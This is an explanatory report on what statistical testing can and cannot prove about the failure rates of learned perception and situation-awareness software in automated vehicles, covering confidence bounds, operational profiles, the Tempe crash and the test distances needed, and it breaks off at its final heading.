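# What counts as a viable statistical guarantee for situation awareness and other partly understood AI functions

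## Situation awareness as a function to be tested

Automated cars, trains and ships rely on learned software, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by engineers. The software uses camera images and other sensor readings to work out what is around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Engineers call this the system's situation awareness. If it is wrong, a car can hit someone even when its steering and brakes work perfectly.

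Before such a vehicle runs without a driver, its maker has to show that it will very rarely fail dangerously. One way is to give a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on how often a defined failure occurs in defined use, with a confidence level and stated assumptions. For example, a maker might state with 95% confidence that its car fails to brake for fewer than one in a million pedestrians who step out in front of it in daylight on the streets of one town.

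### From sensor data to braking

A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, needs v²/2a = 13.9²/14 ≈ 14 metres to stop if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead, that leaves about 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, for the software to produce a decision.

The raw measurements are pixels from cameras, distances and speeds from radar, and a cloud of points from lidar, which times reflected laser pulses. Detection groups some of these pixels and points into an object. Classification labels the object, here as a "pedestrian". Location places it on the road, and tracking links its successive positions to compute a speed and a heading. Detection, classification and location together make up perception. In intent recognition, the software then infers from the pedestrian's position, movement and surroundings whether she is about to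 wait or step out, and computes one or more likely paths for her. If one of those paths crosses the car's own, the planning software brakes.

The term situation awareness comes from the study of human operators such as pilots. Mica Endsley's definition, the most widely used, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. At the kerb, perceiving means detecting a stationary person half a metre from the lane. Comprehending means relating her to the stopped bus across the street, which she may want to catch. Projecting means estimating that she may be in the lane within two seconds.

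Engineers have applied the three levels to machines. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office published when she was the service's chief scientist, called for autonomous systems with a "situation model" analogous to human situation awareness. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) matches the levels to driving software. Perception corresponds to detecting and tracking objects, comprehension to interpreting how they relate to one another, and projection to predicting other road users' movements, which extends well into planning. For a machine, situation awareness therefore refers to data and computations in several parts of the software.

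Tests can easily overlook comprehension, as an example from Ullrich and colleagues shows. Perception finds a similar stretch of free space on two roads. One is a highway with a queue in the right-hand lane, where the car may simply use the space. The other is a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended. Children may come out between the parked vehicles, and even the legal speed may be too high. Whether it is a weekday or a holiday also matters. A test that only checks whether the software has drawn the right boxes around the right objects would give it the same score on both roads.

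How the software is built also affects what a tester can check. Ullrich and colleagues report that most deployed systems are still modular, so a tester can inspect the list of detected objects before it reaches the planner. End-to-end systems, which learn every step from sensor data to driving path together, can perform better but are harder to interpret. Some of them have no intermediate object list to compare with what is on the street.

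### What perception can get wrong

In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein name three kinds of uncertainty that affect any learned perception system. Existential uncertainty concerns whether the system has detected all the relevant objects. It may, for example, miss a pedestrian standing in glare. Classification uncertainty concerns what a detected object is, such as an adult pedestrian, a playing child or a waste bin. State uncertainty concerns physical quantities such as position and speed. If the estimated position is off by half a metre, the system can place a person in the lane when she is on the kerb, and if the estimated speed is wrong, it can mistake someone walking for someone waiting. Fränzle and Hein judge that existential and classification uncertainty remain relatively high.

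A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 showed that the three interact. An Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct its picture of her. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. That was ample time to stop, since the car was travelling at 44 mph and could have stopped in about 28 metres with the hardest braking that Uber's software allowed.

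The software labelled her "vehicle", then "other" (an unknown object), then "vehicle" again. It switched between these two labels several times in about a second, then settled on "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, and without that record it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The predicted path did not lie fully in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then the car could no longer steer around her. A feature meant to prevent false alarms then delayed braking by another second.

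The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The human operator, whom Uber relied on to intervene, had been looking down at her phone, and the NTSB also faulted the company's oversight of its operators. The misperception was therefore one of several contributors to the crash. It is the one that concerns a tester of situation awareness, because the equipment worked and the system detected the object but still got a critical part of the situation wrong.

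### The terms of a safety claim

A claim about failure rates has to specify the conditions under which it applies. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Efficient and real-time perception*, a survey of object detection for automated driving, lists geographic area, road type, weather and traffic among the conditions that a manufacturer specifies. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of routes it had mapped on urban and rural roads, but not highways, at up to 45 mph. It included driving by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow.

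A domain defines which situations can occur, but not how often. To know how often, a tester needs the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in actual use. The road in Tempe carried 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. When the city counted pedestrians along about 500 feet of it at the NTSB's request, it found 66 in 24 hours, and the investigators suspected that a nearby concert had inflated the count. Pedestrians were within the domain but rare in the profile, so a car could drive that stretch many times without meeting one.

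Testers judge whether an output is right by comparing it with the ground truth, the actual state of the world. If a pedestrian stands at the kerb and the software labels her a waste bin, the ground truth is "pedestrian" and the output is an error, however high its confidence score. During a drive the car has only its own outputs, so testers have to establish the ground truth separately, for example by having people label the recorded images.

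The safety target is the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failure for a system or one of its parts. There is no settled figure for automated cars. Fränzle and Hein use human driving as the reference point, with considerably more than a million kilometres between accidents with injuries. They note that the public and the authorities tend to demand better. They contrast this with perception systems in which, when visibility is less than ideal, detection rates often fall below two thirds and classification accuracy easily falls below 90%.

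These figures count different things, but they can be roughly compared. Suppose that a car passes one pedestrian per kilometre and mislabels one in ten. It then makes 100,000 such errors in a million kilometres, the distance in which human drivers have less than one accident with injuries. The car would match human drivers only if nearly all of these errors were harmless. Many would be, since most pedestrians stay on the pavement. Still, Fränzle and Hein expect the error rates of machine perception to stay orders of magnitude above the target, even when it clearly outperforms human vision. They add that achieving an extremely low error rate and proving that it has been achieved are separate problems, both very hard.

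### Complete and incomplete accounts of failure

Engineers have long certified equipment to very low failure rates. For most of it, they relied on a failure-cause model rather than bulk testing of the finished product. Such a model describes the conditions that make a function fail and how its errors spread through the system.

A brake valve suits this approach. It sticks because of corrosion or dirt in the fluid, it leaks because a seal has worn, or it stays shut because its coil has burnt out. Engineers can list such causes and estimate a rate for each from wear tests and returned parts. If the list is complete, the valve's failure rate λ cannot exceed the sum:

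λ ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

If four causes each produce at most one failure in 100 million hours, together they produce at most four in the same time. Engineers can also trace the effects. A leak lowers the pressure, which lengthens the stopping distance by an amount they can calculate.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, draw a similar line between simple automation and learned systems. Anti-lock brakes apply a fairly simple threshold to an easily understood sensor, so established test methods suffice. The paper also cites military equipment containing explosives or propellants, which enters service after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. No feasible test programme could confirm such figures, so the argument relies on knowledge of causes.

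For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, engineers know some of the causes. VVM, a publicly funded German research project on automated driving in cities, studied how phenomena such as reflections, occlusion and limited sensor range affect perception. Roman Gansch of the supplier Bosch presented the work at a meeting whose programme SafeTRANS (2020), a German transport-safety association, has published. Such a catalogue is useful, but nobody can show that it is complete. The network may also fail on an unusual coat, or on a combination of shadow and posture that no engineer would think to write down. The inequality then needs another term:

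λ ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ + r

Here r is the rate of failures from unlisted causes. Without an upper bound on r, engineers cannot bound λ, however carefully they measure the other terms. The U.S. Air Force report acknowledged in 2015 that developers of learning systems often do not fully understand how their systems will behave. In 2026, Ullrich and colleagues still counted explainability and safety assurance among open research questions.

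The spread of errors is just as hard to model in advance. In Tempe, changing an object's label erased its history, which froze its predicted path and kept the car from braking. Investigators could trace that chain afterwards, and Uber changed its software to keep the history. The change fixed one way that misperception could lead to a collision, but nobody knows how many others remain. Sparrow and colleagues point out that when a machine fails to respond properly, nobody knows at the outset whether the fault lies in perceiving, reasoning or selecting an action. Feedback makes this worse in newer designs, where the interpretation of a scene determines which parts of it the perception software processes. Ullrich and colleagues warn that checking each module separately has limits in such designs.

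A current case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis in November 2026. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, and the company had issued corrective software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. This suggests that the repair left some causes in place. It does not prove that the fix made no difference, because comparing the rates before and after it would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

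### Fränzle's question

Martin Fränzle, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg, took up this problem in *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee?* at the same SafeTRANS meeting, held online on 2 December 2020. He observed that knowledge of why object detection, classification and intent interpretation fail, and of how their errors propagate, "remains fragmentary". Rigorous models of the conditions that lead to critical errors and formal analysis of hazardous causal chains therefore seemed out of reach, at least for the time being. Exhaustive physical or virtual testing was a "seemingly straightforward alternative". Fränzle asked whether such statistical methods are conceptually as simple as they seem, but his abstract does not answer the question.

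Testing is attractive because it removes the need for a value of r in the inequality. If a tester drives the car past many pedestrians and counts how often it fails to brake, the count includes failures from unlisted causes. Even if the car never fails, a long run of tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

Even "exhaustive" testing cannot cover every situation. If the scene at the kerb is described by only ten features, such as light, rain, clothing and posture, and each has ten possible values, there are ten billion combinations. Testing one per second would take about 317 years. Simulators can run many tests at once, but ten more features would square the number of combinations. Testers therefore have to run a small fraction of the possible situations and infer how the car would perform in the rest. That inference holds only if the tested situations resemble what the car will meet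 on the road, so testers need to know a good deal about where and among whom it will drive, though they don't need to know why it fails.

Sparrow and colleagues think statistical sampling will not solve the problem, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even when no adversary is trying to provoke a failure. They were writing about military machines, whose missions vary widely. By contrast, a robotaxi company that records every trip in one city can estimate how often its cars pass a pedestrian at a kerb, but it will have far less data on how often a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across an unlit road.

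## The claim that tests can support

Suppose a supplier offers a robotaxi company a pedestrian detector that is "99.9% accurate". The company wants to know how often its cars will fail to detect someone at a kerb, and it cannot work that out from this figure.

A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but neither figure is the accuracy a German customer should expect. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the classifier is right 90.7% of the time.

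The mix of images matters even more for a pedestrian detector, because most images from a moving car show nobody near the lane. If one image in a thousand shows someone there, software that never reports anyone is 99.9% accurate.

### The parts of a claim

A claim that the company could use has six parts. For the pedestrian detector they might be as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The detector has not reported a pedestrian at the kerb by the time the car is 25 metres away from her |
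| Unit of exposure | One encounter, meaning one pedestrian at a kerb whom the car approaches |
| Operational profile | Encounters as they occur on the company's daytime trips in one town, in dry weather, at up to 50 km/h |
| Upper bound | One failure in 1,000 encounters |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Assumptions | The testers noticed every failure, took their encounters from such trips, ran independent trials and used the software version that the company will use |

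The advertised figure then becomes "With 95% confidence, and under these assumptions, the detector misses or detects late at most one in 1,000 of the pedestrians at kerbs whom our cars approach on dry days in this town."

The failure event has to separate errors with different consequences. A car may brake needlessly if its detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, but it may hit a pedestrian the detector misses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented log of a safety monitor that decides 50,000 times whether to intervene or let a car proceed. It makes two needless interventions and misses two necessary ones. Its accuracy score includes all four errors, but only the two missed interventions let a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead.

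The unit of exposure can change the figure by a factor of thousands. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while their aircraft is taxiing. A neural network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in 10% of images. If misses in different images were independent, the probability of seven or more misses in 12 would be

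Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.00005

or one sign in 20,000. The network would be 90% accurate per image, and the system 99.995% accurate per sign. But if glare always made the network miss all 12 images together, the system would fail to confirm one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, and therefore uses the formula only to set requirements, not to check whether a finished system meets them.

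The operational profile is the hardest part to write down. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, concede that nobody can give a formula for the probability of every possible input in a realistic application. They propose instead describing a procedure precisely enough that an independent engineer would know how to collect one random sample. The robotaxi company could number all the kerbside pedestrians its cars approached last month and pick one at random. If it picked a random trip first and then a random pedestrian from that trip, it would give too much weight to people on quiet streets.

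Nessler and colleagues also want a risk analysis of the application to set the upper bound before anyone tests the software. Otherwise a supplier can measure the rate its detector achieves and then declare that rate sufficient.

The upper bound that a test supports is higher than the measured failure rate. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a network that recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. It calculates that a cautious assessor should assume only about 96%, because the sample is small. The network missed 2.1% of the signs in the test, which supports the claim, in the form used in this report, that it misses at most 3.5% of such signs, with 95% confidence.

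### From failure-free tests to a bound

Let p be the probability that the detector fails in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a detector with an unacceptable p would have at most a small probability α of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives

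n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln α / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln α is nearly 3, so the number of tests needed is about three divided by the bound. The supplier needs 2,995 encounters without a failure to support its bound of one in 1,000, and 29,956 to support a bound of one in 10,000.

If the detector fails once, the tester can still support the same bound with a longer test. The probability of at most one failure includes a second term, for the n different encounters in which that failure could occur:

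(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

When p is one in 10,000 and α is 0.05, n is about 47,400. Each further failure adds another term and increases n again.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 66,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,100 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If she plans 30,000 encounters, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400, she gives the detector two chances to pass. A detector with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 then has a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

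Some proposals use a cruder formula that requires far more trials. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a scheme for certifying AI systems, calculates sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to lie from the true one. The inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it doesn't use the fact that counts of very rare events vary little. To get from zero failures to a bound of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it requires −ln α / 2p² ≈ 150 million trials instead of 30,000. Pai uses the same inequality for the less demanding task of estimating a per-image miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, and still needs 26,393 independent images. He calls such sample sizes pessimistic and suggests that other methods could reduce them.

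### Hours and kilometres

Some failures do not belong to any particular encounter. A car can brake for a phantom obstacle at any moment on an empty road. For these, testers count hours or kilometres and assume that failures occur independently at a constant average rate λ. This is the Poisson model, and the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting it to at most α gives

λ ≤ −ln α / t ≈ 3 / t at 95% confidence

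A maker that wants to show fewer than one accident with injuries per million kilometres therefore needs to drive three million kilometres without such an accident. A hundred cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would take 100 days. If one such accident happened, the maker would need 4.74 million kilometres in total.

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) warns against putting hours into a formula for trials, since three hours of operation may contain no trials, one, or 500. To convert between failures per encounter and failures per hour, the company has to know how often encounters occur. If a car approaches 20 pedestrians at kerbs each hour, one failure in 10,000 encounters amounts to one in 500 hours. In a suburb where it approaches two each hour, the same rate amounts to one failure in 5,000 hours.

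### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector with a true failure probability of one in 10,000 or worse would pass a test of 30,000 independent encounters at most 5% of the time.

A detector that passes does not necessarily have a 95% probability of meeting the bound. Suppose that 100 suppliers submit detectors which all fail twice in 10,000 encounters on average. Each has a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. Probably none will pass, but if one does, it still does not meet the bound. To calculate the probability that a given detector meets the bound, the tester also needs to state how likely that was before the test, as in Bayesian inference.

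A higher confidence level does not make the detector safer either. With the same 30,000 clean encounters, the tester can state an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence or about one in 6,500 at 99%. The true rate may be far lower than both. Only the upper bound matters for safety. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) point out in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that users have no interest in how confident they can be that a system is worse than some figure.

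The 5% chance of error in a 95% confidence level covers only bad luck in which encounters were sampled, not testers overlooking failures or driving on the wrong streets. A company could raise its confidence level to 99.9% and still be wrong for either reason.

### How a fixed network can fail by chance

Once trained, a typical detection network is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer for exactly the same image. It may therefore seem odd to give it a probability of failure.

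The chance lies in which images arrive. Pai writes the failure probability of a network f as

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1_f(x) × Pr(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The network determines 1_f(x), and its surroundings determine Pr(x).

Suppose that a detector misses only pedestrians who wear a dark coat against a low sun, and misses all of them. If they make up one in 20,000 of its encounters with pedestrians over the year, its failure probability is one in 20,000. In December they may make up one in 2,000, and the failure probability is then ten times as high, even though the software is the same. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, makes the same point about conventional programs. When people speak of a program's reliability, they can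 only mean its reliability in a particular environment.

### The objection that software does not fail at random

Many engineers distrust this use of probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that hardware fails at random because parts corrode and wear out, whereas software fails because of faults in its design. These failures are systematic, meaning that the same circumstances always cause them. Daniels and Tudor think that statistical models make unwarranted assumptions about software and give over-optimistic failure rates. Industry standards differ. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing, but DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics because the available methods were not considered trustworthy.

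Daniels and Tudor give two examples. In the first, a program adds one to a counter every time it runs, and the counter jumps from 65,535 back to zero, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Just before that failure, the zero-failure formula would have given a bound of about one in 22,000. The second program cannot handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and the program would have failed the next day.

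Littlewood had answered the general objection two decades earlier. The word "systematic" describes how a fault leads to a failure, not when failures occur in use. Nobody knows when the next input that triggers the fault will arrive, so engineers need probabilities for software as much as for hardware.

Braband and Schäbe, who work for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, apply this view to machine learning in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that a learned system can meet the predictability requirement in safety standards if its behaviour is statistically predictable. Its errors should then count towards the standard's limit on random dangerous failures. At the lowest of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, a system may fail on at most one demand in ten. In their example, they allot half of this 0.1 to hardware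 and half to a simple learned classifier. They divide the classifier's 0.05 equally, with 0.025 for wrong classifications and 0.025 for the possibility that its developers estimated its parameters badly from the training sample.

Braband and Schäbe attribute these failures to random behaviour of the software. Pai's account is more exact for a network that no longer learns, because it does not depend on randomness inside the software. Engineers use fault trees to calculate how component failures combine into a system failure. In aviation, they normally include only hardware failures, but Pai argues that they can include a network's errors too, because the calculations require only a probability, which comes from the distribution of inputs.

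Ladkin replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial for the counter program. If an engineer resets the memory before each run, earlier runs cannot affect the outcome. If she does not, the runs are not independent and the formula does not apply. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and the test's operational profile did not include a leap day, which is when the program failed. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake in sampling.

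The replies successfully defend the concept, but testers of automated cars could still easily make the errors described in the examples. A network that looks at one image at a time may have no memory, but the tracking software that uses its output does. In Tempe, the predicted path depended on how recently the software had changed the woman's label. Single images are therefore poor trials for that system. A whole encounter, from when the pedestrian comes into view until the car has passed, is better because the tracker starts with no history of her.

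The length of a test run can matter for the same reason. Daniels and Tudor doubt that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. He is right if every trial starts from the same state. But if a program slowly fills its memory and crashes after ten hours, one-hour runs will never reveal the fault. Test cars should therefore run for as long between restarts as cars in service do.

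Engineers have used the method on critical software where the conditions hold. The computerised primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. By the zero-failure formula, 4,603 successful demands would support this at 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence. They consider the assumptions plausible for reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands. The assumptions are less plausible for a car in a city, which may approach its next pedestrian within seconds and in the same glare.

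### Four premises

Both sides of the dispute agree that the result depends on conditions. For the detector there are four:

1. The testers record failures correctly. If they notice only half of the failures, 30,000 apparently clean encounters support a bound of one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000.
2. They draw the tests from the operational profile. If they test only in summer, they learn little about pedestrians in dark coats against a low December sun.
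3. The trials are independent. Suppose that 30,000 test images show 300 pedestrians, with 100 images of each. If the detector gets either all or none of a person's images right, there are only 300 trials, and they support a bound of one in 100.
4. The system in use is the system tested. This includes the software version, the hardware it runs on and the sensors that feed it.

A test can violate the second premise without anyone noticing, because engineers may not know everything that affects their system. Ladkin recounts a trial in the North Sea in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals to see how this would affect a ship. The ship's radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer said that it did not use the signals, but one small component turned out to rely on them for timing. Running the radar without failure in normal reception, for however long, would not have supported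 any claim about its reliability under jamming.

Even a correct profile may go out of date. Pai notes that the failure probability stays constant only while the distribution of inputs does, and that a claim should therefore cover a period in which the distribution is likely to stay constant. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes an onboard monitor that makes the vehicle perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, when conditions leave the range the certificate covers. This helps with weather the monitor can detect, but not with a gradual change in how people dress or cross the road.

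The fourth premise creates a problem whenever a test finds a fault, because developers will want to repair the fault and the repair may introduce a new one of unknown size. Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the repair. If a detector fails in encounter 29,000 and its developers retrain it, the supplier starts counting again from zero. Daniels and Tudor insist on the same rule unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data.

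### Benchmarks, coverage and proofs

Suppliers often offer similar-looking evidence, such as a benchmark score, which is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test images. A fixed set suits researchers who are comparing training methods, because everyone faces the same task. Nessler and colleagues argue that it cannot support certification, and that testers should instead draw fresh random samples after training has ended. Once suppliers have a financial stake in the results on a particular set, nobody can rule out that information about it has influenced the training, even if only through what the engineers remember.

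Coverage figures measure how much of a network or its operating conditions the tests have exercised. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that became active during testing. Combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, that appeared in at least one test. Wiesbrock accepts that tests of a network's internal structure can point to systematic errors, but neither figure measures how often the network fails. If a detector passes in 99 of 100 combinations, the one in which it fails may account for a fifth of all encounters or for one in a million.

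*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) combines coverage with a confidence level. Its method sorts driving situations into five levels of risk. It excludes situations that are trivially safe or in which no car could avoid a collision, and samples the rest to balance coverage and risk. A car that passes every sampled test gets a certificate that it avoids collisions in a given proportion of situations. To turn this into a collision rate per kilometre, an engineer would still have to weight the situations by how often they occur on the road.

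Conformal prediction also gives a statistical guarantee. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, so the guarantee is about the set and not directly about collisions.

A formal proof needs neither a confidence level nor an operational profile, because it covers every input in a defined set. Engineers can prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter a small neural network's output. But they can only prove properties they can specify exactly, and nobody has specified exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A maker may therefore be able to prove that the car brakes whenever the software reports someone in its path, but must rely on a statistical claim about how often the software fails to report a person who is there.

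## How much testing rare failures demand

Testing for very rare failures usually takes too long to be practical, even when all four premises hold: the testers notice every failure, draw their trials from the operational profile, keep the trials independent and test the system that will go into service.

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a passenger aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. To support that bound at 95% confidence, testers need −ln 0.05 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need 342,000 years, and a thousand would need 342 years. The target is not excessive, because at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993)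 point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

### Why repairing faults does not shorten the test

Developers normally repair the faults they find, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest repair. If the extrapolation could be trusted, developers might be able to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour without running the three billion hours of tests. Two pairs of researchers argued in 1993 that this approach does not work.

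Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Flight-control software that reads its inputs ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so to meet that target it can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. They took data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed faults from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs with one fault removed and on 0.077% with six removed.

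They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these failure rates. On that line, each repair cuts the rate to about a quarter, and the program meets the target once its developers have removed 23 faults. But they have to find the 23rd fault first, and according to the model it causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs per second, running that many takes 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that a line fitted to six points holds over another eleven orders of magnitude.

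Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a growth model put the average time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long after nearly twelve times as much testing.

This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each remaining fault rarely causes a failure, so it takes longer to find and removing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Most growth models also assume that every repair works. A tester who doubts this has to start a new failure-free run after a repair.

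So how much does a run without failures show? If an assessor has no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will run for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed before the test that the system was that reliable.

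Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built a system that reliable, nobody would know it until after a great deal of use. They preferred designs whose safety does not depend on ultra-reliable software. Draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors already followed this approach, and let no one assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Miles without a death

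The target for cars is less strict, because human drivers kill people far more often than aircraft systems fail catastrophically. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. The American death rate they used was 1.09 per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. With no deaths in the test, the distance needed at 95% confidence is

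−ln 0.05 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

At an average of 30 mph, this distance amounts to about nine million hours of driving, compared with three billion hours for the aircraft. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

Even a car that is safer than human drivers will often fail this test. A car that causes 20% fewer deaths per mile has only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one that causes 90% fewer has a 74% chance. A longer test could allow some deaths, but the maker of the 20% safer car would need more than six billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that companies would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what they want to show. They conclude that existing fleets would take tens or hundreds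 of years to drive that far, and that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013, so bounding the injury rate at that level takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Some engineers have questioned whether Kalra and Paddock chose their numbers to support a conclusion they had already reached. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's reply from an engineers' mailing list. Strigini said he did not know, but that the conclusion is correct given its assumptions, which are that neither the car nor its use changes and that accident-free driving is the only evidence. The second assumption is more open to challenge, since makers usually have other evidence about their cars.

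### Hours for each safety integrity level

Industrial standards also set less extreme targets. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of dangerous failures per hour. Braband and Schäbe considered whether a maker could qualify a learned system by its record in use. They give a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, the least demanding level, and 300 million for SIL 4.

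These two figures do not fit the same rule. The table uses the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence to compare them with the bands reproduced in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours to show the upper edge | Clean hours to show the lower edge | Braband and Schäbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 million | 3 million |
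| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 million | |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 million | |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3 billion | 300 million |

The SIL 1 figure matches the lower edge of its band, while the SIL 4 figure matches the upper edge. Meeting the upper edge is enough to place a system in a band, so 300,000 hours without a failure would be enough for SIL 1, and 3 million would already support SIL 2. A maker who used the published SIL 1 figure would therefore test ten times as long as necessary, which errs on the side of safety.

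A hundred test cars that each drive ten hours a day would collect 300,000 hours in ten months and 3 million in a little over eight years. They would need about 820 years for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe say experience shows that this many hours are hard to accumulate, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the learned model itself.

### Software that can run millions of tests

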